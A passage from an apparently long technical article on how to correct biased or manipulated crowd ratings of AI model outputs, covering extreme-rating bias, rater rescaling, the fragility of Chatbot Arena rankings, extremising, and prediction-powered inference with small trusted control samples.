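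An operator can't work out the response rates from the pool alone, and without them can only guess at the right weights. Halving the weight of all ones and fives would only lower the pool's average to 3.79. The average can also be nearly right by luck. If 40% of the one-star users rated instead of 20%, the pool would average 3.59, but 45% of its ratings would still be fives.

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the ratings cluster at the top, with a few in the middle and some at the bottom. People with extreme opinions are more willing to write reviews, which they call "an important driver" of this pattern. An earlier version, *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (2019), called it "the main driver". The softer wording seems right, because people also tend to buy what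 they expect to like, which produces five-star opinions before anyone decides whether to write a review.

Ratings alone can't separate these causes. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used a hotel group's private guest surveys, which showed how satisfied guests were whether or not they also posted a public review. Among guests who weren't asked for a review, those with extreme experiences posted more often than those with moderate ones, and the very dissatisfied posted most often.

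Even so, the public reviews overstated the average private rating. The same can happen in the chatbot example. If 40% of one-star users and 20% of five-star users respond, the average is still slightly too high, because there are four times as many five-star users. Karaman's private ratings are also incomplete, since they come only from guests who chose to answer a survey.

### Asking for ratings

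An operator can also ask users to rate, which brings in some who would have stayed silent. The hotel group asked a random part of its survey takers for a public review. Karaman found that this made everyone more likely to post, especially guests with moderate experiences. The distribution of stars came closer to the private ratings, although the extremes remained overrepresented. The average did not become more accurate, because solicited and unsolicited reviews overstated it equally.

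Asking customers for reviews doesn't always increase the share of middle ratings. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) compared prompted and unprompted reviews in a set of 238,809 from four online retailers. Reviews prompted by email had a larger share of fours and fives, a much smaller share of ones and twos, and about the same share of threes. Without private ratings, it is hard to tell which group was closer to the opinions of all customers.

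Asking people for reviews also makes a score react less to changes in a product. In October 2019, Steam, an online store for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games in *Ask More, Hear Less*. The number of reviews written just after the three-hour mark rose to 4.25 times the number written just before it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at that mark grew by 6.6 percentage points.

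They then compared monthly changes in approval. Before the prompt, a 10-point change in approval among reviews from the first two hours of play came with a 7.3-point change among reviews from just past three hours. Afterwards, it came with a change of only 1.8 points. For reviews from just under three hours, the corresponding change fell much less, from 8.1 points to 6.4.

Part of this is arithmetic. If complaints rise enough to halve the ratio of positive to negative reviews, approval falls from 50% to 33%, but from 90% to only 82%. A warning triggered by a ten-point drop would miss the second case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that the prompt mainly changed how to interpret the score. Each review carried less information, but the number of reviews rose so much that the overall loss of information was too small to distinguish from zero.

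When developers admitted to a failure, the score even fell more than it had before the prompt, by 2.9 points instead of 1.0. Angry ratings can therefore help detect failures even if they misrepresent the average user. An AI company could use prompted ratings to estimate satisfaction and unprompted ratings to notice a bad update. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose using separate samples to measure level and change, but they present this as an idea that still needs testing.

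### Raters who use the ends of the scale

Some raters give five stars to an answer that is just fine and one star to an answer that falls slightly short. If one person rates four answers 1, 5, 5 and 1 while another rates them 4, 3, 3 and 4, the averages are 2.5, 4, 4 and 2.5. The two raters prefer opposite answers, but the averages rank the answers the way the rater with the wider range did.

Rescaling each rater separately gives them equal influence. The operator subtracts rater $j$'s own mean $\bar y_j$ from each rating $y_{ij}$ and divides by that rater's standard deviation $s_j$:

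$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar y_j}{s_j}$$

The first rater's scores become -1, 1, 1 and -1, and the second's become 1, -1, -1 and 1, so they cancel out.

Like the correction for severe raters, rescaling works best when the operator assigns answers at random. It also removes information about whether users are satisfied, because the rescaled score only compares answers with one another. If someone has given nothing but fives, $s_j$ is zero and the formula fails.

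Raters with few ratings pose a similar problem. A common remedy is to pull their variance towards the average for all raters, for example by adding ten imaginary ratings with average variance. If a rater's three ratings have a variance of 4 and the average variance is 1.15, the operator would use a variance of $(3 \times 4 + 10 \times 1.15)/13 = 1.8$.

Using a wide range of ratings isn't a sign of expertise. *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2020) argues that people with more experience writing reviews are more likely to avoid extreme ratings. If so, experienced reviewers have less influence on the differences between products under a plain average, and rescaling restores that influence.

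### Trimmed means and medians

If someone plants extreme ratings, the obvious defence is a score that extreme values can't move far. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end, say the highest and lowest 10%, and averages the rest. A *bounded-influence* score $\theta$ keeps all the ratings but caps the pull of each one. It solves

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(-c, \min(c,\, y_i - \theta)\bigr) = 0$$

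where $c$ is the cap. A very large cap gives the mean and a very small one gives the median.

The table starts with 100 honest ratings that have the same distribution as the users above, then adds 11 planted ones.

| Score | Honest ratings only | With 11 planted fives | With 11 planted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.69 | 3.30 |
| Trimmed mean (10% at each end) | 3.63 | 3.80 | 3.37 |
| Bounded influence (cap of 1 star) | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.45 |
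| Median | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Trimming doesn't help here. The planted five-star ratings push honest five-star ratings out of the trimmed part and into the average, so the trimmed mean rises slightly more than the plain mean. The median doesn't change when five-star ratings are planted, but it drops a whole star when one-star ratings are. Trimming works much better when a single reported value can be enormous. If nine users report that an answer saved them 10 minutes and a tenth reports 10,000, the mean is 1,009 minutes and the trimmed mean is 10. A five-star scale already prevents such outliers, because no two ratings can differ by more than four stars.

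All three alternatives distort the score when honest opinion is divided. If 55 users give five stars and 45 give one, the mean is 3.2, the bounded-influence score is 4.2 and the median is 5. Adding 11 more one-star ratings drops the median from 5 to 1. If a chatbot works perfectly for 90% of users and fails badly for the other 10%, the trimmed mean is 5.0 because it discards the ratings from the users who had the problem.

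Limiting each account's influence, as Tournesol does, is usually better than giving extreme ratings less weight. If one account adds 100 one-star ratings to the 100 honest ones, the mean falls from 3.55 to 2.28. If the operator averages each account's ratings first, it falls only to 3.52. Limiting each account's influence doesn't penalise sincere users for being angry or delighted, but it fails against someone with many accounts.

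### Surprising losses in pairwise votes

A vote between two models can be extreme even without stars, as when a top model loses to a much weaker one. In a Bradley-Terry fit, as in Elo, a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of a win. A model with a 511-point lead is predicted to win 95% of votes. Each win then has a pull of 0.05 and each loss 0.95, so one upset offsets 19 wins.

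*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. The method estimates how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removes the votes that contributed most, and refits the scores to check that the order has changed. Removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a far weaker model (Vicuna-13B in one vote and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other).

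| Data | Judges | Removals that changed first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
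| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench consists of 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is why its ranking is more stable. But MT-bench also covers only six models, and their own tests show that the top place is harder to change when the leader is further ahead. When they took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required 38 removals instead of 2. Without the models in second to fifth place, it required 63. MT-bench's ranking may therefore be more stable because of better judges, a wider lead, or both.

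The two Chatbot Arena votes mattered because the top two models were almost tied. For a model with 1,700 votes, about the average in these data, removing one such upset raises the score by roughly half a point, so two removals can reverse a lead of at most about one point. Chance alone shifts the score of such a model by around 8 points. Random removals had much less effect. When Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In all the other datasets, the leader stayed first every time.

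*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same 57,477 votes and also tested reversed and added votes. Removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine was enough to change the leader. The paper's search method doesn't always find the smallest set, so five removals is consistent with the earlier finding that two were enough.

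Huang, Shen and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model has to overtake the other by enough that their 95% intervals no longer overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. An operator can therefore avoid much, but not all, of the problem by calling close models tied. Arena has ranked models by whether their intervals overlap, and under that rule removing 29 votes could still change which models shared first place.

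None of this is evidence of fraud. The search examines every result and picks the most damaging votes to remove, and an outsider can't delete other people's votes. Close contests always contain such votes. If A beats B by 501 votes to 499, removing three of A's wins reverses the result, even if every voter was honest. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told The Decoder that the voters may have mis-clicked or not paid attention (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). GPT-5.1 preferred the losing answer in both cases, but that doesn't prove the voters wrong. A stable ranking doesn't rule out fraud either, since enough planted votes can produce a lead that survives the removal of 1% of the data.

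It would be a mistake to delete upsets because they are surprising. A model that wins 95% of its votes is supposed to lose 5%. If an operator deletes half of those losses, the model's lead grows from 511 points to 632. A better approach is to assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of all votes are coin flips and to replace the predicted chance $p$ of a win with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

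With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the pull of the upset falls from 0.95 to 0.45, because the fit can now partly attribute it to a careless click. But setting $\varepsilon$ too high makes the gaps between models too wide. Oyarhoseini and colleagues list outlier-resistant versions of the Bradley-Terry model as future work.

### Extremising

For some questions, extreme ratings should count for more. Suppose three raters check whether an AI model's answer is factually correct, and each puts the probability at 70%. Their average is also 70%, which is the right figure if they all read the same web page. But if each found a different piece of evidence, and the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the odds multiply to $(0.7/0.3)^3 = 12.7$, a probability of 93%.

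*Extremising* pushes an averaged probability away from 50% to allow for such separate evidence. It multiplies the average log-odds of the $n$ raters by a factor $a$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The suitable factor is 1 if raters share all their evidence and $n$ if they share none. With a factor of 2, the three judgments of 70% combine to give 84%.

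Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, asked 376 people to judge the probability of each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Averaging the log-odds of their judgments made the group underconfident, while adding them made it far too confident. The best multiplier for the average log-odds therefore lay between 1 and the number of raters.

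Confident judgments also helped the group decide which claims were true. A single person was right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote about 70%. The average of 100 probabilities was right about 75% of the time. Averaging log-odds instead, which gives even more weight to judgments near 0% or 100%, raised this to about 77%. The log-odds need a limit, because a single answer of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and would determine the average regardless of the other answers.

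People differed in how they used the scale here too. Using 600 claims with known answers, Stinson and colleagues estimated a bias $b_j$ and a confidence factor $c_j$ for each rater, then replaced the rater's log-odds $\ell$ with $\ell/c_j - b_j$. For an unbiased rater whose log-odds are twice what the evidence supports ($c_j = 2$), an answer of 90% becomes 75%. With this correction, accuracy on the other 600 claims rose to about 82%. Applying one correction to the whole group brought no improvement. Extremising by a common factor can't improve this kind of accuracy either, because it only makes the stated confidence more realistic and never moves a probability across 50%.

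Like the Dawid-Skene model, extremising distorts scores on questions of taste. If 60% of users prefer model A to model B, extremising by a factor of 2 would turn this into 69% and double A's lead from 70 points to 141. One user's preference for A isn't partial evidence that other users are wrong to prefer B, though the votes are evidence of whether most users prefer A. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen users vote for A, most users almost certainly prefer A, but the best estimate of the share is still 60%.

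## Can a small trusted sample correct a large unverified pool?

A few hundred trusted ratings can remove a large bias from a pool of any size if trusted raters judge a random selection of the outputs the pool rated. This selection, with both sets of ratings, is the *control sample*. It shows how far the pool's ratings differ from the trusted ones, so an operator can correct the pool's score without knowing who its raters are or why they took part.

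The two-pool formula for verified raters compared averages from separate sets of ratings, so chance differences between the sets made the pool's bias hard to estimate. In a control sample, both groups rate the same outputs. If the sample happens to contain unusually good outputs, both averages rise, and much of this effect cancels out when the operator compares them.

### Adding the mean gap

Suppose the pool has given one yes/no rating to each of 100,000 outputs and called 72% of them acceptable. The operator picks 400 of these outputs at random and asks trusted raters to judge them.

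| | Pool says yes | Pool says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted raters say yes | 56% | 4% | 60% |
| Trusted raters say no | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Total | 71% | 29% | 100% |

On these 400 outputs, the pool's figure is 11 points higher than the trusted one. The correction takes 11 points off the pool's overall 72% and gives 61%. If $F$ stands for pool ratings, $Y$ for trusted ratings, $N$ for all outputs and $n$ for the control outputs, the corrected score is

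$$\hat\theta = \bar F_N + (\bar Y_n - \bar F_n)$$

Because the controls are chosen at random, the expected gap on them equals the gap across all outputs. The corrected score is therefore unbiased relative to the trusted raters, however biased the pool is.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published the method in *Science* in 2023. They called it *prediction-powered inference* because the unverified ratings are usually a machine-learning model's predictions. The formula has the same structure as the doubly robust estimate.

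With a large pool, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gap on the control sample, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(Y-F)}{n} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two ratings of the same output. In the example, $Y-F$ is 1 on 4% of outputs, -1 on 15% and 0 on the rest. Its variance is $0.19 - 0.11^2 = 0.178$. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.1 points.

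The 400 trusted ratings alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Adding the 100,000 pool ratings improves accuracy about as much as adding 140 more trusted ones, so most of the accuracy comes from the trusted ratings. Without correction, the pool would be only about as accurate as 20 trusted ratings because of its 11-point bias.

The correction can also make the estimate worse. If the pool's raters clicked "yes" at random 71% of the time, the corrected score would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 3.3 points, so the operator would do better to ignore the pool and use the trusted sample alone.

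### Tuning the correction

To avoid this, an operator can apply only part of the correction. With a weight $\lambda$ on the pool, the score becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

A weight of 0 gives the trusted average and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The score is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, because $\bar F_N$ and $\bar F_n$ have the same expected value. The operator can therefore choose $\lambda$ purely to reduce the variance, which for a large pool is

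$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, the slope of a regression of trusted ratings on pool ratings. The variance is then

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

In the example, the covariance is $0.56 - 0.60 \times 0.71 = 0.134$ and the variance of the pool's ratings is $0.71 \times 0.29 = 0.206$, so $\lambda = 0.65$. The tuned score is $60 + 0.65 \times (72-71)$, or about 60.7%, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

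For yes/no ratings, the tuned correction amounts to post-stratification by the pool's verdict. Trusted raters accept 79% of the outputs that the pool accepted and 14% of those it rejected. Weighting these figures by the overall shares of outputs that the pool accepted (72%) and rejected (28%) gives 60.7% again.

The squared correlation here is 0.36. The tuned score is as precise as $1/(1-0.36) = 1.57$ times as many trusted ratings, or 628 instead of 400, so the pool is worth about 228 more trusted ratings. The general limit on the gain is

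$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

| Correlation between pool and trusted ratings | Trusted ratings that would match 400 plus a very large pool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

A larger pool can bring the score closer to this limit but not past it. In the example, the standard error would still be 2.0 points with 4,000 pool ratings instead of 100,000.

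*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the tuned score is never less precise than the trusted ratings alone at the best value of $\lambda$. It also points out that the sign of the correlation doesn't matter. If the pool tends to reject what trusted raters accept, $\lambda$ is negative and the pool still helps.

An operator has to estimate $\lambda$ from the control sample, which makes the result less precise. For normally distributed ratings, this multiplies the variance by about $1 + 1/(n-3)$. The increase is negligible with 400 control outputs but 8% with 15, at which point using a pool with a correlation below about 0.28 would make the estimate worse than ignoring the pool.

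### Double sampling

Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, called *double sampling*, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. A researcher records something cheap to measure on a large sample and something expensive to measure on a small part of it. For example, a forester can estimate the volume of 1,000 trees by eye, then fell and measure 50 of them. Survey textbooks call the tuned correction the regression estimator. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein worked out the case of yes/no classifications that contain errors, and his formula for the gain also depends on the squared correlation.

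The newer work extends the correction from averages to other quantities, including Bradley-Terry scores. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give its general form. For pairwise votes, the operator looks for the strengths that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{control}} \ell(y_i) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(f_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{control}} \ell(f_i)\right)$$

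where $\ell$ is the usual $-\log p$ of a vote, $y_i$ is a trusted vote and $f_i$ is a pool vote. The term in brackets adds the pool's evidence from all the comparisons and subtracts its evidence from those that trusted raters also judged.

A ranking needs control outputs from every model, because the pool may favour some models over others. Suppose the pool accepts 75% of model A's outputs and 69% of model B's, but trusted raters would accept 60% and 62%. Subtracting the average gap of 11 points from both pool scores gives 64% and 58%, which leaves the models in the wrong order. The operator therefore needs to estimate the gap separately for each model. At 400 control outputs per model, the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would require 170,800 trusted ratings.

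Gao and colleagues show that the gain for a comparison of two systems depends on how closely the difference between the systems' trusted ratings on each prompt correlates with the difference between their cheap ratings. This correlation can be much lower than the correlation between the ratings themselves. If some prompts are hard for every model, the pool and the trusted raters will both rate the answers to those prompts lower, so their ratings will correlate even if the pool can't tell the two models apart.

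### Correcting with known error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses the test's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$, which the Dawid-Skene model estimates for raters. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is acceptable, the pool will accept a share

$$q = s\,\theta + (1-t)(1-\theta)$$

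and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In the example, the pool accepts 56 of every 60 acceptable outputs, so $s = 0.933$, and rejects 25 of every 40 unacceptable ones, so $t = 0.625$. With $q = 0.72$, the result is $0.345/0.558 = 61.8\%$.

The standard error would be about 0.25 points if the operator knew both rates exactly, but it is 3.2 points if the operator estimates them from the 400 control outputs, which is worse than the 2.4 points from the trusted ratings alone. With estimated rates, the formula amounts to a correction with $\lambda = 1/0.558 = 1.79$, far above the best weight of 0.65.

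Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "Oracle Gap" in *Noisy but Valid*. They take a small set of human labels and a large set of verdicts from an AI judge, and use the two error rates to test whether an AI model's failure rate is below a set limit.

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good outputs. The judge would flag 27.5% of outputs from a model at the limit. Feng and colleagues' formula lowers this threshold to allow for chance. With 10,000 verdicts and known error rates, the model passes if its estimated failure rate is below about 24%. If the error rates come from 100 human labels, the estimate must be below about 17%. A direct test on those 100 labels, without the judge, requires an estimate below about 18%, so in this case the judge makes it slightly harder for a safe model to pass.

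Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method has less statistical power than versions of prediction-powered inference. They prefer it because the two error rates show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses these rates in its estimate and allows them to vary between kinds of output.

Error rates also have the advantage that they can remain valid when output quality changes. Suppose that next month only 40% of outputs are acceptable, but the raters make mistakes at the same rates. The raters will accept 59.8% of outputs. Subtracting last month's gap of 11 points would give 48.8%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 40%.

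### How much can a cheap rater save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and 90% of a judge's verdicts on those answers are correct. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would provide no information. In the most informative case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the answers' actual correctness is 0.44, and the gain is 1.8. If both accuracies are 99%, the gain is 1.98.

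The arithmetic is the same for a crowd. In the earlier example, the pool agreed with the trusted raters on 81% of outputs and only 60% of outputs were acceptable, so the limit of two didn't apply. But if 95% of a model's outputs were acceptable, the pool would have to be right on more than 95% of all outputs for the gain to exceed two. Better models therefore make it harder for a pool to replace trusted ratings. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the limit allows.

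*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) derives rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. These values correspond to gains of 1.67 and 1.25. Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. The pool in the example, with a squared correlation of 0.36, falls just short of the 0.4 threshold, but an operator that already has the pool's ratings gets the equivalent of 228 extra trusted ratings at no additional cost.

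Arawjo also found that running ordinary statistical tests on an AI judge's uncorrected scores produced false findings in simulations. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error still has some bias, and in a test on many precise scores, that bias will look like a real difference.

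### Tests with AI judges

In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Abhishek Divekar of Amazon used the correction to estimate the share of relevant products among a product search engine's first four results. Divekar combined human labels for 30 search queries with verdicts from an AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, on 60,000 more. The standard error fell from 4.45 points to 3.50. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would have required labeling about 48 queries, 1.6 times as many.

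The 60,000 verdicts cost $946. Divekar found that 3,000 gave nearly the same standard error, which would cost about $47 at the same price per verdict. Using a smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, for the full set cost $79 and lowered the standard error to 3.86.

Divekar then used 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments to rank three versions of a working search system. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by 4.07%. A random guess would pick the best of three versions a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

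Without the correction, the AI judge couldn't distinguish the three versions. Divekar attributes this to an upward bias that affected all three similarly. But an equal bias would have cancelled out in the comparison, so the judge's errors probably also differed between versions.

Leaderboards such as Arena pose a harder problem because they don't choose pairs of models with equal probability. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to these cases by dividing each human vote, and the AI prediction for the same comparison, by the probability that the platform would show that pair. It also gives the AI judge's predictions a separate weight for each pair of models, so they can count for less where they are poor.

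The researchers tested the method on ten models, using 10,000 votes and an AI judge's predictions for 30,000 further prompts. In 90% of rounds, the simulated platform chose a pair from the five models with the highest scores at the time, and in the other 10% it chose any pair at random. The judge had a single weight throughout. Compared with using only the votes, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 36%, so 10,000 votes provided about as much information as 15,600 would have without it. Average interval widths are directly comparable across methods only if the intervals contain the true value as often as they are supposed to, so the researchers also checked how often the intervals contained the true gap between two models.

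 The table gives the lowest figure among the 45 pairs of models. The intervals were supposed to contain the truth 90% of the time.

| Method | Platform favours the current top five | Platform follows a rule modelled on Arena's |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only, no adjustment for unequal chances | 40% | 72% |
| Votes only, with the adjustment | 88% | 88% |
| Standard tuned correction, no adjustment | 0% | 17% |
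| Sargent and colleagues' correction | 88% | 88% |

The standard correction did worse than using the votes alone. It made the intervals narrower but left them centred on the wrong values. With the adjustment for unequal chances, the corrected intervals were 19% narrower than those from votes alone and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

The votes in this experiment came from a reward model, an AI model that predicts how much people will like an answer, rather than from real people. It scored both answers, and the one with the higher score got the vote. Real voters are less consistent, so an AI judge would probably predict their votes less well, and the gain would be smaller. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if human preferences are noisy, a platform can't phase out human votes on a pair of models and keep the usual rate of improvement in precision.

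A single weight wastes information if the pool's ratings are good for some outputs and useless for others. Suppose half the outputs are casual chats, where the pool agrees with trusted raters 90% of the time, and half are technical answers, where it agrees 50% of the time. If half the outputs of each kind are acceptable, the correlation between the pool's ratings and the trusted ratings is 0.8 for chats, 0 for technical answers and 0.4 overall. Correcting the two kinds separately then gives a gain of 1.47, compared with 1.19 for a single weight.

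Xu and Sun's method finds such regions from the data and applies the correction only there. In one of their examples, the overall correlation is zero, so the tuned correction gains nothing, but using the predictions for only half of the cases reduces the variance by up to 16%. They report that the method also reduced the need for expensive labels in a real evaluation of language models.

### Crowds as the cheap rater

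All of these experiments use AI models as the cheap rater, and direct tests on human crowds seem to be very rare. The closest is probably the random sample of Arena votes that Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck. It was effectively a control sample, but the researchers used it to assess the votes, not to correct the leaderboard.

The formulas apply whether the unverified ratings come from people or programs. They also work with only one pool vote per output, unlike the Dawid-Skene model, so an operator could use them on Arena's votes. But a crowd's correlation with trusted raters may be lower than an AI judge's, because a different person with different habits rates each output.

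An operator can raise the correlation between pool and trusted ratings by collecting several pool ratings per output. Suppose that two pool raters' verdicts on the same output have a correlation of 0.5. If the pool in the example rated 20,000 outputs five times each, instead of 100,000 outputs once, the squared correlation of the average rating with the trusted one would rise from 0.36 to 0.61. The 400 trusted ratings would then be worth nearly 1,000 instead of 628. Losing 80,000 outputs hardly matters, because 20,000 is still 50 times the size of the control sample. Adding raters can't remove errors that they all share, so the gain in this example would never exceed a factor of about 3.7.

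### Arena's AutoEval

Arena introduced AutoEval scores on 30 July 2026 to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. The scores combine human and automated ratings, but they don't correct the crowd's ratings.

Arena trains a reward model on millions of its own pairwise votes. To rate a new model, it takes real prompts and answers from the live site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to judge each pair. These automated votes then enter the ordinary ranking with human votes on other models. The result carries an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

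To check the scores, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The AutoEval ranking correlated with the live ranking at above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when the gap exceeded 15.

Arena reported these figures itself, and they measure how well AutoEval predicts the votes of Arena's users. If those users overlook factual errors or favour long answers, accurate predictions of their votes will reproduce the same bias. A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve when a list includes both very strong and very weak models. The seven-point gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard is below the 10-point mark.

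AutoEval could still be a useful cheap rater. If Arena compared the reward model's votes with human votes on the same pairs of answers, it could estimate the average gap between them for a new model and correct that model's score within the first few hundred votes. That would remove the reward model's errors relative to Arena's users. To correct the users' own errors, Arena would also need trusted raters to judge a random sample of the same pairs.

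### Choosing the control outputs

The correction is unbiased only if the control outputs are a random sample. Suppose the pool gives a raw score of 72%, overrating chats by 5 points and technical answers by 17. If each type makes up half of the outputs, the true gap is 11 points and the corrected score should be 61%. But if 80% of the control outputs are chats, because trusted raters get through them faster, the measured gap is only 7.4 points and the corrected score is 64.6%.

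Control outputs can have unequal chances of selection if the operator sets and records those chances. The operator can then weight each output by the inverse of its chance, as with pairs of models. Oversampling technical answers may improve precision if the gap varies more among them. But if trusted raters can skip outputs they find difficult, the operator no longer knows the chances, and the result may be biased even though the original selection was random.

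The pool's raters must not be able to tell which outputs are controls. If raters recognise the controls and take more care with them, they might accept 62% of them instead of 71%. The measured gap would then shrink from 11 points to 2, and the corrected score would be 70%. The simplest protection is to draw the control sample after the pool has finished rating. If an operator keeps inserting the same test outputs, raters can learn to recognise them. Trusted raters shouldn't see the pool's verdicts, since these could influence their own and make the gap look smaller than it is.

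### Do the trusted raters measure the right thing?

The correction moves the score towards the one the trusted raters would give. If experts accept 60% of outputs and users like 72%, the gap may partly reflect users' mistakes, but it may also reflect a difference in taste. If the score is meant to measure user satisfaction, the trusted raters should therefore be a random sample of users.

Even suitable raters differ in leniency, and the standard error of 2.0 points accounts only for the choice of outputs. Suppose that trusted raters' leniency has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that four of them share the 400 control outputs equally. This adds an error of $5/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$ points, for a total of 3.2. Giving the same four people more outputs wouldn't reduce the error from rater differences. Spreading the 400 outputs over 20 raters would bring the total down to 2.3.

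The control outputs also represent only the outputs the pool has rated. If hobbyists wrote the prompts, the corrected score measures only how good the answers to their prompts are. An operator interested in other users also has to reweight the prompts.

### How long does a correction last?

The gap between the pool's ratings and the trusted raters' may change within months. Divekar warns that the correction can fail if control outputs and other outputs come from different periods. The Rogan-Gladen formula can handle a change in output quality, but not a change in the raters. On Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes drifted by 1.71 points a month. If a pool's approval rate drifted that fast while the trusted raters' standards stayed the same, a six-month-old correction would be off by about 10 points.

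Drift is also hard to detect with small samples. If an operator measures the gap twice, each time on 400 control outputs, the difference between the results has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap would have to change by about 6 points for the operator to distinguish the change from chance. Spreading control outputs evenly over the whole rating period, for example 100 a week for four weeks, is therefore better than collecting them all at the start. The average gap in the control sample then matches the average gap in the pool, even if the raters changed during that period.

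Detecting small differences between models still requires many trusted votes. Separating two models seven points apart takes about 9,500 direct votes, and a gain of 1.57 would reduce that only to about 6,000 trusted votes.

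## Can trusted ratings help when most raters are dishonest?

A control sample can correct a pool's average however dishonest its raters are, but it doesn't show which outputs are good. In the earlier example, if a company had kept every output the pool accepted, for instance to train its next model, 21% of those outputs would have been unacceptable. To choose better, the company has to know which raters to believe about the outputs that no trusted rater has seen.

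The majority vote of several raters is a reasonable guide when most raters are honest, but when most are dishonest, it follows whatever they have agreed on. If 70% of raters always vote for the opposite of the truth, the majority is always wrong, and the operator can learn from a few trusted ratings to reverse it. But reversing the majority doesn't help if the dishonest raters follow a plan that has nothing to do with quality.

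### Narrowing the pool to a few explanations

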